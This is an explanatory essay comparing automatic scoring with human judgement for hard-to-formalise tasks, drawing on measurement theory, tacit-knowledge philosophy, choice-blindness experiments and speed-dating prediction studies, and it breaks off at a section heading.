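# Automatic Evaluation or Human Judgement for Tasks That Are Easy to Judge but Hard to Formalise

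## What is gained and lost when a machine judges in place of a person?

Automatic evaluation replaces a person's verdict on how good something is with a score that a computer produces without a person. In human judgement, a person reaches the verdict by looking at, visiting, reading or meeting the thing judged. The choice between them is hardest where people judge quickly and with some confidence, but nobody has managed to write a formal specification, which is a rule stated fully enough that a machine can apply it and reach the intended verdict.

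Someone choosing a flat from 500 listings can filter them by price and floor area in seconds, because every listing gives both. She also cares whether the living room is bright and whether she can hear the road from the bedroom, and she has to visit to judge that. At an hour a visit, seeing all 500 would take more than twelve full working weeks, so she filters the listings and visits some of those left. The filter takes little effort and applies the same criteria to every listing. But if she sets a minimum of 50 square metres, it may exclude a 49-square-metre flat she would have taken on sight, and she will never find out.

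A visit is a slow judgement, but quick ones become expensive too once there are enough of them. At ten seconds each, a million comparisons take about 2,800 hours, or some sixteen months of one person's full-time work. Comparisons pile up fast because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of items: 500 flats make 124,750 pairs. A project called Place Pulse 2.0 collected 1.17 million comparisons of street photographs from 56 cities, as Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, recount. It had 110,988 photographs, so even that effort could cover at most about one possible pair in 5,000. (Expert grading of written work, at minutes or hours apiece, is worse.)

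### Three standards of correctness

How accurate a machine is depends on what would make its verdict right, and there are three quite different candidates.

When a doctor and a machine both predict whether a patient will relapse, the later outcome shows who was right, and the machine may prove more accurate. In *There are many types of human evaluation!*, Reiter argues that researchers should use outcomes far more often when they test software that writes text. To test a program meant to help people stop smoking, his group checked whether smokers stopped. One of his students timed how long doctors took to correct a program's summaries of medical consultations. Reiter thinks such measures usually reveal more than asking people to rate the text. But they are slow, and some judgements have to be made before any outcome exists.

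Do I like this flat? Here the judge's own preference is the standard, and a machine can at best match the buyer; it has no ground on which to overrule her. (Whether she will still like the flat after a winter in it is a question about a later outcome, and she can certainly be wrong about that.)

Whether a report is good enough to send depends on a professional standard that nobody has fully written down. It is not just a matter of one reader's liking, because a tired partner who approves a bad report has made a mistake by that standard. The outcome doesn't quite settle the question either, since a poor report may do no harm and a good one may go unread. The usual stand-in for the standard is the consensus of competent judges. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) takes this approach to essays, defining an essay's true score as the average it would get from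 the whole population of raters. By that definition, a machine can be more accurate than any one rater but not more accurate than the consensus.

### Bias, noise and agreement

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise*, use a stopwatch to illustrate two kinds of error, bias and noise. A person presses the lap button five times without looking at the display, trying to leave ten seconds between presses. If the laps last 9.1, 9.6, 9.3, 9.8 and 9.2 seconds, their mean is 9.4, so the bias, which is error in a consistent direction, is −0.6 seconds. The noise, which is error that varies from one judgement to the next, is the scatter of the laps around 9.4. Their standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the mean) is 0.26 seconds. The average squared error is the bias squared plus the noise squared, here 0.36 + 0.07 = 0.43.

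Averaging reduces only the noise. The mean of a hundred such laps has a tenth of the noise of a single lap and the same bias.

Replacing a person with a machine usually removes some noise but adds some bias. A buyer rates a flat higher on a sunny morning than on a wet evening, while a formula gives the same listing the same score every time. The formula's errors are consistent too. If it overrates flats photographed with a wide-angle lens, it overrates all of them, and running it again on the same photographs repeats the error. Averaging the impressions of ten friends who visit a flat gives a better judgement than relying on one friend, but averaging ten runs of the formula gives no improvement over one run.

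All of this assumes that there is a true value to miss, like the ten-second mark. Prospect's review *Signal failure* objects that there often isn't one, and *Noise* itself admits that its error equation does not apply to evaluative judgements, where a true value is hard to pin down. The objection seems right for flats, since two buyers can disagree about a north-facing studio without either being wrong. It has less force for the report, because professionals do treat a colleague's odd verdict as a mistake. *Signal failure* also cites the concession in *Noise* that errors in opposite directions are rarely equally serious, which squared error ignores. If the filter wrongly accepts a flat, the buyer wastes an hour, but if it wrongly rejects one, she can lose the best flat on the market.

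Even when no true value is available, we can measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often, or how closely, two people's judgements of the same thing match. If two friends each say yes or no to ten flats and give the same answer on eight, they agree 80% of the time. But if each of them rejects nine flats in ten, that is no better than chance, which would make them agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

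When people give marks, the usual measure of agreement is the correlation, a number from −1 to 1 for how closely two sets of marks rise and fall together. If one friend marks five flats 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another marks them 2, 1, 4, 3, 5, the correlation is 0.8. If the second friend instead marks every flat exactly one point lower than the first, the correlation is 1, although the two never give the same mark. A high correlation is therefore compatible with a large bias. It is enough for choosing the best flat, but it can mislead badly when the question is whether a flat meets a minimum standard.

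People can disagree widely even on judgements that feel immediate. Parkinson and colleagues asked people in Huddersfield, in northern England, to look at street photographs, imagine standing there, and rate how safe they would feel from 1 to 5. Two people rating the same photograph differed by 1.17 points on average, compared with an expected 1.6 if they had picked numbers at random, with all five equally likely.

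### From comparisons to scores

People often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to put a number on either. A pairwise comparison asks only for that. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 (Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s), turns many such comparisons into one score for each item. It gives each item i a score s_i and sets

P(i preferred to j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

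The predicted probability depends only on the gap between the scores. If flat A scores 1.2 and flat B scores 0.2, the gap is 1, and the model gives A a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 0.73, of winning the comparison. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88.

In practice, statisticians start from the recorded choices and use the formula to find the scores that make those choices most probable. If people preferred A to B in 73 comparisons out of 100, the best-fitting gap is about 1. If they preferred B to a third flat, C, equally often, A scores two points above C, and the model predicts that A would win 88% of the time, although nobody has compared A with C. A sample of comparisons can therefore rank 500 flats without anyone comparing all 124,750 pairs. Chess ratings use the same formula on a different scale.

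The drawback is that the model assumes all options can be ranked on a single scale. Someone choosing a flat may prefer A to B for the light, B to C for the quiet and C to A for the rent, and no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences. The model also merges people whose tastes differ. If half of people always choose A over B and the other half always choose B, the two flats get the same scores as they would if everyone chose by tossing a coin, even though in the first case it matters to each person which flat they live in.

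### What disagreement among judges does to the measurement

Suppose researchers test a machine by comparing its scores with one person's marks, and the correlation is 0.48. Part of the shortfall belongs to the machine and part to the person, whose marks contain noise that no machine could predict. A formula from classical test theory separates them:

correlation(machine, one judge) = correlation(machine, consensus) × √correlation(judge, another judge)

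Uto sets out the reasoning for essays, and treats each judge's mark as a true score plus an error. The errors average zero, do not depend on the true score and are uncorrelated between judges. Let V be the variance of the true scores (the square of their standard deviation) and E the variance of the errors. Two judges' marks have only the true score in common, so they correlate at V/(V + E). One judge's marks correlate with the true score at the square root of that number. A machine with no information about a judge's errors can match that judge only through the true score, so its correlation with the judge's marks is its correlation with the true score multiplied by the same square root.

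If V is 36 and E is 64, two judges correlate at 0.36, which has a square root of 0.6. A machine that correlates at 0.8 with the consensus will then correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 with one judge, and even a flawless machine would correlate at only 0.6.

The prediction closely matches at least one large set of ratings. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) reports that pairs of raters correlated at 0.393 on the fluency of language learners' speech. The formula therefore predicts a correlation of √0.393, or 0.627, between one rater and the consensus. The measured correlation with the consensus of 80 raters was 0.621.

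In the example with round numbers, the flawless machine's scores correlate at 0.6 with a judge's, while a second human judge's scores correlate at 0.36. A claim that a machine "agrees with people better than people agree with each other" can therefore be true of quite an ordinary machine, because fitting a score to many people's marks averages out much of the noise. Uto makes the same point about essay scoring, where researchers have often treated agreement between two human raters as the most a machine could reach, although the real limit is well above that.

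Averaging the ratings of more judges reduces noise, and the Spearman–Brown formula shows by how much. If two judges correlate at r, the average of n judges has a reliability (the correlation it would have with the average of n other judges) of nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). The highest correlation a machine could reach with that average is the square root of its reliability. For the Huddersfield photographs, Parkinson and colleagues put r at 0.138, so a perfect machine could correlate at about 0.37 with one person's ratings, 0.78 with the average of ten people and 0.87 with the average of twenty. Their classifier reached 0.262 against averages of about seven ratings, where a perfect one would have reached a little over 0.7, so most of its shortfall from a correlation of 1 was due to the classifier rather than to noise in the ratings.

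Reliable human reference ratings therefore require many raters. *SCRIBE* (2026), which used human ratings of meaning, would have needed about 14 raters for each item shown out of context and 25 to 29 for each item shown in context to reach a reliability of 0.90. By the same formula, the street photographs would need about 56 raters each. Parkinson and colleagues scored 654,115 images by machine. Collecting 56 human ratings of each image, at ten seconds a rating, would take more than 100,000 hours.

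The formula works only when its assumptions hold, and one recognisable way they fail is when raters share a bias, which Uto warns about. If everyone views a flat on a weekday morning, nobody hears the bar downstairs, and averaging a hundred viewers' marks doesn't correct the mistake. A machine trained on those marks will copy the mistake and score well when tested against marks with the same bias.

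Personal taste makes the formula wrong in the other direction. A machine that has seen this buyer's past choices has information about how she departs from the consensus, so it can correlate with her more closely than the formula allows. Her own consistency then limits how high that correlation can go.

The result also depends on how the ratings are grouped. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of automatic judgements about AI and occupations, includes human ratings whose reliability was 0.093 when averaged by occupation and 0.731 when the same raters' scores were averaged by broader family. The implied limits for a perfect machine are about 0.30 and 0.85. The paper says the lower figure depends on assumptions and does not treat it as a universal ceiling, which seems the right way to treat any such number.

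### Kinds of automatic score

Automatic scores differ mainly in how much of the rule somebody has to write down beforehand.

A fixed formula, such as price per square metre, requires every criterion to be specified in advance. In language research, formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that a text shares with a reference answer. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but qualities outside the formula don't affect the score.

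A test checks whether something meets a condition. A programmer runs code to see whether it returns the right output, and the buyer might use a route planner to check that the journey to work takes under forty minutes. A test is more flexible than a formula that scores the text of a program, because it accepts any code that returns the right output, however it is written, but someone still has to think of every condition that matters.

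A learned evaluator replaces the written rule with examples. People judge a limited set of cases, and a model trained on those judgements predicts how they would judge others. Uto describes this change in essay scoring, where early systems relied on features designed by hand and later neural networks learned their own features from marked essays. The weakness of this method is its reliance on the examples. Parkinson and colleagues trained their classifier on just 49 rated photographs, taken in a different country from the streets it was to score. Another version did 44% better on their benchmark but no better against the ratings from Huddersfield.

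A language-model judge is a language model instructed, in ordinary words, to score or compare work in place of a person. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made an early systematic study of this method in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted to rank chatbots by how much people liked their answers, but human votes were slow and costly to gather, and a rule-based program looked extremely hard to write. Formulas that count the words an answer shares with a reference answer do not work on open questions, which have no reference answer. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

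GPT-4 was also biased towards the answer it saw first. When the researchers swapped the order of two very similar answers, its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases, and in 30% it chose whichever answer came first. The test was deliberately hard and the models are long out of date, but the remedy is still instructive. For large evaluations, Zheng and colleagues suggest putting the answers in random order. Each verdict remains as unreliable as before, but the bias becomes random noise, which averaging over many verdicts can reduce.

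The flat buyer could give such a judge all 500 listings, including photographs, and a paragraph describing what she wants. She would still have to describe in that paragraph what she notices when she arrives at a flat, most of which she has never put into words.

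## Why can people make judgements whose rule they cannot state?

The buyer's trouble with her paragraph could have several causes. She may respond to features of a flat that she has no words for, or the flats she likes may have no single feature in common. The features may matter only in combination. Or she may not yet have the preference she is trying to describe. Each cause creates a different problem for a machine that has to judge for her.

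### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher of science, called this kind of knowledge tacit. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". He gives the example that we can pick out the face of someone we know among a million strangers, but usually can't say how.

The police had begun to show witnesses pictures of noses, mouths and other features, from which a witness could assemble a fair likeness of a face he remembered. Polanyi considered the objection that people may therefore be able to tell what they know if someone gives them the means. He replied that the witness still has to match the pictured features with the ones he remembers, and cannot say how he does that either.

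In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi described how he thought such recognition works. A hand moving in front of the eyes keeps changing its apparent size, shape and colour, yet the viewer sees one unchanging hand because he combines many clues from his visual field, his eye muscles and even his inner ear. Adults do this almost without effort, although they had to learn it early in life. On this account, a buyer who says that a room "feels right" is reporting the result of combining many clues that she cannot list.

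The strength of Polanyi's claim depends on what "tell" means. *Tacit knowledge* (2020), a philosophical essay, points out that his remark suggests defining the tacit by what it is not, so we first need to settle what counts as telling. Most people cannot tell what a face looks like if that means describing it well enough for a stranger to pick it out, but nearly everyone can if pointing at a photograph and saying "that's her" is enough. Similarly, the buyer who cannot define a bright room can still sort forty photographs into bright and gloomy, and a learned evaluator needs only the sorted photographs.

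### Concepts with no common feature

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked readers to look for something that all games have in common. Chess has a winner and a loser, but a child throwing a ball against a wall has no opponent. Tennis takes skill, but many dice games take none. Wittgenstein found overlapping similarities but no feature that every game shared. He compared this to the way family members resemble one another, some in build, others in walk or eye colour. Philosophers now call it family resemblance.

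"Charming" may work like this for streets. Suppose people call four streets charming:

- one with trees, cafés and old houses
- one with cafés, old houses and a river
- one with old houses, a river and trees
- one with a river, trees and cafés

Any two of these four streets share two features, but no feature is common to all four, so no single feature explains why they are all charming.

Still, the rule "at least three of the four features" covers every street on the list, and a computer could easily apply it. But if people also call a fifth street charming, and it has only a steep flight of steps and washing strung between the houses, they have to extend the rule, and nothing in the old version determines how. Wittgenstein thought that people had extended the concept of number in this way, to new cases that resembled the old ones.

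Even his main example is open to dispute. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers, for example, could carry the ball to the hole, but they agree not to. The definition fits a surprising number of games, though it fits a children's ring dance badly. If Suits is even roughly right, people used the word "game" competently for centuries before anyone found the common feature, so their failure to name one is weak evidence that none exists.

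### Features that interact

Heavy foot traffic is good outside a café but bad outside a bedroom, so if someone asks the buyer whether she likes busy streets, she can only say that it depends.

Suppose she gives a café +1 on a busy street and −1 on a quiet one, and gives a bedroom the opposite marks. Busyness makes no difference on average across the two, so a formula that only adds up points for each feature would give it a weight of zero, even though it reverses her verdict on both places. The formula needs a separate term for the combination of place and busyness.

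One such term is easy to add. But 20 yes-or-no features make 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and 1,048,576 (2^20) complete combinations. Each complete combination could in principle require its own verdict, and the buyer's 500 listings include at most about one in 2,100 of them.

Probably nobody's taste is that intricate. Still, even a few interactions are hard to notice in oneself. The psychologists Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, reject most claims about the power of unconscious thought, but their account of decisions leaves room for this possibility. A doctor might know which features of a mammogram she relies on and still be unaware of the complex, non-linear rule by which she combines them. (In a non-linear rule, the features do not simply add up.)

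### Preferences that form on contact

Sometimes a person has no preference to describe until they encounter the options. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of gambles, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a lower chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. If they had been consulting a fixed ranking, choosing and pricing would have produced the same order. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argued that people often construct a preference as they answer, and that the form of the question affects which preference they form. A question about price, for instance, draws attention to the size of the prize.

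Someone buying a flat may write that she wants somewhere modern with a balcony, then walk into an old flat at six in the evening, see the sun across the floorboards and want that one. She could not have included the light in her description because she had no view about it until she stood in the room.

The resulting preference is also hers alone, and a friend standing beside her may find the room too hot. (Researchers who try to predict from questionnaires who will like whom at a speed-dating event face both difficulties at once.)

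Some parts of a preference are stable. Someone who can't bear damp dislikes it before and after the visit, however the question is worded. Some of the experimental evidence that people improvise their preferences is also shaky. In 1993 Eldar Shafir reported that people asked to reject one of two options often rejected the one that others picked when asked to choose. In 2018 a large replication project retested one of his eight problems and did not find support for the effect. Shafir objected, among other things, that one problem was too few.

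### What people say when someone asks for their reasons

One way to get a rule from the buyer is to ask her after each visit why she liked or disliked the flat. Some well-known experiments suggest that her answers would be a poor basis for one, although critics have found weaknesses in all of these experiments.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe posing as market researchers and asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but none of them mentioned its position when explaining their choice. When asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it. A similar test with four different nightgowns and 378 people also showed a preference for the right-hand side.

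Nisbett also ran a study with Bellows in which people read a long file on a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview, to measure how much each one changed readers' opinions. They then asked the readers what had influenced them. The readers' answers correlated with the measured effects at 0.94 for judgements of the woman's intelligence, but at −0.31 for how much they liked her. Other people, who guessed how such details would affect opinions without seeing the file, were about as accurate as the readers in both cases.

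Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain a judgement by asking themselves what would plausibly cause one like it, rather than by looking back at how they made it. For judgements of intelligence, their culture supplies a good answer. Reversing Polanyi's phrase, Nisbett and Wilson wrote that "we sometimes tell more than we can know". They acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

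Newell and Shanks argue that the shoppers could have been right about their own reasons. People usually looked at the stockings from left to right. If a shopper switched to the next pair whenever it seemed no worse than the last, she would always end up with the right-most of the identical pairs, and she would be telling the truth when she said she was judging quality. They compare her to a woman who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's, since nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice.

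A philosopher commenting on Newell and Shanks adds that the stockings were identical, so the shoppers had no good reason to report and any reason they gave was bound to be wrong. Drawing conclusions about introspection from that would be like testing colour vision in dim light. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects instead that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, which is the proper object of introspection. Smith and Miller reanalysed the job-application study in 1978 and found evidence that readers did have some access to their own reasoning. Sher and Winkielman (2014), however, think that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influence.

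However, the defence of the shoppers is little help to someone trying to write a rule. Even if "quality" was an honest answer, a machine instructed to choose the best-quality stockings could not have reproduced their choices. It would also have needed the order in which they looked at the stockings and how they dealt with ties, and nobody volunteered either.

Asking people for reasons can also change their judgement. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 students' ratings of five strawberry jams with experts' ratings. The jams came 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th in an expert ranking of 45, according to JoVE, a publisher of filmed experiments. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, while the others wrote about an unrelated decision. The students' ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.55 when they had not given reasons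 and 0.11 when they had, according to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, which draws on a later book by Newell and Shanks. A possible explanation is that people who give reasons put too much weight on qualities that are easy to name, such as chunkiness.

The experiment was small, and most of the students wrote their reasons only after tasting all five jams, so they may have misremembered. In an early version, five people wrote their reasons straight after each jam and agreed with the experts more closely, but five people are too few to be conclusive. Experts are also an odd standard for what a student enjoys. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) used a better one, the choosers' own later satisfaction. People who had analysed their reasons before choosing a poster were less pleased with it some weeks later than people who had not.

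This does not mean that people choose better without thinking. In an early study that the MIT Press Reader describes, 60% of those who solved anagrams before choosing picked the best of four imaginary cars, compared with 25% of those who spent the time deliberating. In a later experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option whether or not they had deliberated.

People will also give reasons for choices they never made. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women each and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed the switch at once in only 46 of 354 trials (13%). The figure was no more than 26% even when it included everyone who later claimed to have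 suspected something. Yet Sauerland (2014), in *This is the person you selected*, recounts that when the researchers described such a trick afterwards, most people were confident they would have spotted it.

About 13% of the explanations were plainly invented, because they mentioned a feature that only the substituted face had, such as earrings. Another 11% fitted only the face the person had originally chosen, so people sometimes still gave part of their real reason. Independent raters found the explanations for switched photographs just as confident and detailed as those for real choices.

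The result has held up in other settings. Hall (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick in a shop, where customers tasted jam and smelled tea and again missed most of the switches. UCF Pressbooks' *Thinking and Intelligence* describes a repeat of the face experiment with participants of Asian descent, with similar results. But participants who say nothing may still have noticed a switch, since these experiments do not ask them to report a mismatch and they may prefer not to make a fuss. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, measured participants' pupils as well as their behaviour and found signs that participants detect some switches without saying so.

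The trick can also change what people like. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) showed people the same pairs of faces a second time. People were more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected if the faces had been switched the first time. This is much what one would expect if people partly construct their preferences as they go.

### From "cannot be stated" to "cannot be automated"

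A machine can learn to make some judgements even when people can neither state the rule nor reliably explain their choices. Unlike a fixed formula, a learned evaluator does not need somebody to write the rule down. Polanyi's own example was recognising a face, which phones now do to unlock for their owners, although no engineer wrote down how to recognise one. The economist David Autor gave the name "Polanyi's paradox" to the difficulty of automating what people cannot explain, and in 2014 he was already discussing machine learning as a way round it.

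The person may not have used the rule an observer has in mind, either. Newell and Shanks discuss experiments in which people study strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then judge which new strings belong with them. People can often do this without being able to state the rules. In many cases, a better explanation than unconscious learning of the rules is that they compare each new string with whole strings they remember. The buyer may judge flats similarly, by their likeness to her grandmother's kitchen or to a bedsit she hated. A machine can do something similar if it stores the flats she has rated and gives each new one the average rating of those most like it. Someone still has to decide what makes two flats alike.

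So a learned evaluator can work without a stated rule, and in some fields a formula fitted to an expert's past judgements has outperformed the expert. The evaluator can learn from clues that a flat buyer cannot name, but only if the data contain them, and a listing does not record the smell of the stairwell. If features interact, it may need ratings for far more flats than she will ever visit. If her preference forms during the visit, her earlier choices may be a poor guide to it.

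In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist of science Harry Collins distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge. The first is merely unstated, because people keep it secret or do not realise that others lack it. An estate agent who knows which blocks have thin floors could write that down. The second depends on the body. Cyclists keep their balance without knowing the physics, but engineers can work out the physics and build a machine that balances. The third, which Collins called collective tacit knowledge, depends on social conventions. A cyclist riding through traffic has to understand what a driver's nod means, and such conventions vary between places and change over time. Collins argued that people acquire this knowledge by taking part in a society and that nobody knew how to build a machine that could do the same.

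Judging whether a room is bright is more like balancing on the bicycle. Judging whether a neighbourhood is fashionable, or whether a report is too blunt for its client, is more like riding in traffic, because the answer depends on what other people currently think. Language models have weakened Collins's case, because they pick up many conventions from vast amounts of human writing without living among the people who wrote it. But that writing comes from particular places and times. When grey kitchens go out of fashion, the buyer finds out by visiting her friends, but a model trained on ten-year-old listings will keep giving such kitchens high scores until somebody supplies newer judgements.

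### Checking a rule that nobody has stated

A programmer can check tax software against the tax code, but can check a model that has learned one buyer's taste only against more of her verdicts, because no text sets out what she likes.

Many different rules would agree with those verdicts. Suppose she has said yes or no to 500 flats, each with a different combination of the 20 features. Each of the other 1,048,076 combinations could be a yes or a no, so 2^1,048,076 different rules would reproduce all her answers. Training methods exclude nearly all of these by favouring simpler rules, but nobody can look up whether her taste is simple in the same way.

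The surviving rules can differ in ways that matter. If estate agents mostly use wide-angle lenses for bright flats, a model may learn to recognise the lens instead of the light. It will agree with the buyer on almost every listing, but it will mistake a gloomy flat for a bright one if the agent used the same lens.

If an engineer managed to extract the rule from the model and told her that she likes east-facing kitchens and avoids carpets, her agreement would show mainly that the rule sounds plausible to her. The stocking shoppers denied that position had affected them, although it predicted their choices, and people in the face experiment defended choices they had not made. A better check is to have the model predict her verdict on flats she has not yet seen, then compare its predictions with her verdicts after she visits them.

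Researchers who build software that writes text often have no stated standard to check it against. In *The Great Misalignment Problem in Human Evaluation of NLP Methods*, Hämäläinen and Alnajjar (2021) examined ten randomly chosen papers that reported human evaluation at a leading language-technology conference. Six did not define the problem they addressed. The definition, the method and the questions put to the judges matched in only one. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar acknowledge that the sample is small.

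Hämäläinen and Alnajjar recommend defining the problem narrowly and asking judges concrete questions about it, such as questions about metre and rhyme if the program was designed to handle them. They learned this partly from their own work on humorous headlines, where the judges' verdicts contradicted their own impression of the output. They blamed their questions, which were so abstract that people could read more into the text than was there. Concrete questions make the answers easier to interpret, but judges who are asked only about metre and rhyme can't report that a poem is dull.

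## How well can a machine predict which person or place someone will prefer?

Researchers have compared machines' predictions with people's verdicts on both people and places. Psychologists have tried to predict which strangers people would want after a four-minute date, and computer scientists have tried to predict which of two photographed streets people would call safer, livelier or more beautiful. The street predictions look far more successful, but the psychologists had a harder task because they were predicting whom one particular person would like.

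### The three parts of a rating

Suppose three women each go on a date with the same three men, A, B and C, and rate them out of ten.

| | A | B | C | Average given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 6 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Second rater | 9 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Third rater | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Average received | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Some women give higher ratings than others, whoever they meet. The first rater averages 6, 1 above the overall mean of 5, and the third averages 4, 1 below it. Some men also get higher ratings than others, whoever they meet. A averages 7, 2 above the mean, and C averages 3, 2 below it.

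If only these two general effects mattered, we could predict every rating by adding them to 5. The first rater would give A a rating of 5 + 1 + 2 = 8 and B a rating of 5 + 1 + 0 = 6, so she would prefer A. She actually gave A 6 and B 8. The differences from the predictions, −2 for A and +2 for B, are specific to her pairing with each man.

The squared distances of the nine ratings from 5 add up to 46. The raters' general tendencies account for 6 of that, the men's general appeal for 24 and the pair-specific leftovers for 16. General appeal is the largest part, so a matchmaker who knew only that would do fairly well. She would send all three women to A, which suits two of them, but the first would rather have had B. (A would also have a busy week.)

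A rater's general tendency to rate high or low doesn't help anyone choose for her, because it shifts all her ratings equally. A dating service can use it only to identify people who are likely to say yes to almost anybody.

With one rating per date, researchers can't tell how much of a leftover is noise. The first rater may have misjudged the scale when she marked A. Researchers need several measurements of each date to separate the pair-specific part from such error.

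### Four-minute dates

*Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (Joel, Eastwick and Finkel, 2017) is the best-known attempt to predict all three parts. It used data from 15 speed-dating events in 2005 and 2007, which 350 undergraduates attended. A week or two beforehand, each student spent half an hour on a questionnaire about their personality, their values, how they rated their own traits and what they wanted in a partner. The questionnaire produced 182 measures for the 2005 group and 112 for the 2007 group. At the event, each student met about a dozen people of the opposite sex for four minutes each. After every date, they answered three questions about how much they liked and desired the person, on a scale from 1 to 9.

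The pair-specific part was the largest, at about a third of the variation in desire. The partner's general appeal made up 23–26% and the rater's general tendency 12–14%. The rest was measurement error.

Joel and colleagues then tried to predict each part with random forests, each a collection of 5,000 decision trees. Each tree splits a random sample of the cases into groups using yes-or-no conditions on the questionnaire answers, such as whether the man rated his own warmth above 5, and then predicts the average of each group. The forest averages its trees' predictions, and the researchers check it on cases that the trees did not use. Because a tree can split on the woman's answers after splitting on the man's, it can capture interactions that nobody specified in advance. For example, if extraverted men appealed mainly to women with low self-esteem, a forest could detect that pattern.

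| Part of desire | Share of variation | Predicted from questionnaires | Correlation when trained on 2005 and tested on 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater's general tendency | 12–14% | 4–18% | 0.19 |
| Partner's general appeal | 23–26% | 7–27% | 0.26 |
| Pair-specific | about a third | none | −0.06 (men), 0.02 (women) |

(The range of 7–27% comes from the paper's summary. Its detailed results give 18–27%.)

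For the pair-specific part, the forests mostly did slightly worse than a model that predicts the same number for every date. They did better on popularity, partly because people know roughly how popular they are. Students who rated themselves as attractive and desirable got higher ratings from their dates.

To test whether random forests could detect pair-specific desire, Joel and colleagues generated artificial dates in which desire depended on combinations of his traits and her preferences. The forests found the combinations. They were also given the impressions that students reported immediately after each real date, and these predicted 16–29% of the pair-specific part of desire. The best predictor was a feeling of chemistry. A matchmaker could not use this result, because reporting chemistry is very nearly the same as reporting desire, but it shows that the pair-specific scores contained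 more than noise. The scores' reliability was above 0.8, so by the formula for imperfect ratings a flawless predictor could have correlated with them at about 0.9.

Joel and colleagues leave three explanations open. First, the questionnaires may have left out the questions that matter. Second, desire may depend on many interactions, each too weak to detect without thousands of participants. The 2005 forests had 958 dates to learn from, and there are 32,761 ways to pair one of the man's 181 answers with one of the woman's. Third, most of the pair-specific part may not exist until two people meet. If it depends on whether the conversation reaches a film they both love, a questionnaire of any length will fail to predict it.

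"None" also applies only to people who already have a lot in common, since the students were all about 19 or 20. In a more varied group, some pair-specific preferences would be easy to predict, because 20-year-olds mostly want to date other 20-year-olds and 40-year-olds mostly don't. Dating sites can use a simple age filter for this, much as the flat buyer filters by price. It is harder to know what a machine can add after these obvious filters, and a group of similar students is a reasonable test of that. The study did not measure who would be happy together ten years later.

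### Acquaintances instead of strangers

People may need longer than four minutes to discover whether someone suits them. Eastwick, Joel and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting romantic interest during early relationship development*, followed 208 single first-year students for seven months. Every three weeks the students named the two people they were most interested in and reported on everyone they had named so far, 1,065 potential partners in all. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before running the forests, so they could not choose an analysis for its results.

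They compared two sets of predictors. One contained 159 measures of the student, such as personality and ideal partner. The other contained 30 measures of how the student saw the potential partner, such as how attractive or dependable he seemed. The student's view of the partner predicted about 36% of their initial interest, and the student's own traits about 11%. (In a stricter check, the traits predicted at most 3%.)

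Adding the student's traits to their view of the partner improved the prediction by only 2.9 percentage points on average, and none of the 16 comparisons the researchers tested was statistically significant. An improvement would be expected if certain kinds of people are drawn to certain kinds of partner. For example, someone who wants a funny partner should respond more strongly to finding somebody funny. A direct test also found no sign that students were especially interested in people who matched their stated ideals. Eastwick and colleagues report that in 43 earlier datasets on established couples, traits added about one point.

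This is weaker evidence about matchmaking than the speed dates, because the potential partners did not fill in questionnaires themselves, so the study could not test whether both people's answers together would have predicted anything. It does make it less likely that compatibility follows some rule about traits that takes longer than four minutes to show.

In Nikos-Rose's article on the study for the University of California, Eastwick says that outsiders' ratings of physical attractiveness did not predict which potential partners the students desired most. He takes this as a sign that people at this stage look for compatibility rather than for the most desirable partner they can get. The way the list was made may also explain the result, because a student had picked each person on it as one of the two most interesting people they had met. If the flat buyer visits only flats above 50 square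 metres, floor area may no longer predict which one she takes, although it mattered a great deal to which ones she saw.

### Simulated dates and brain signals

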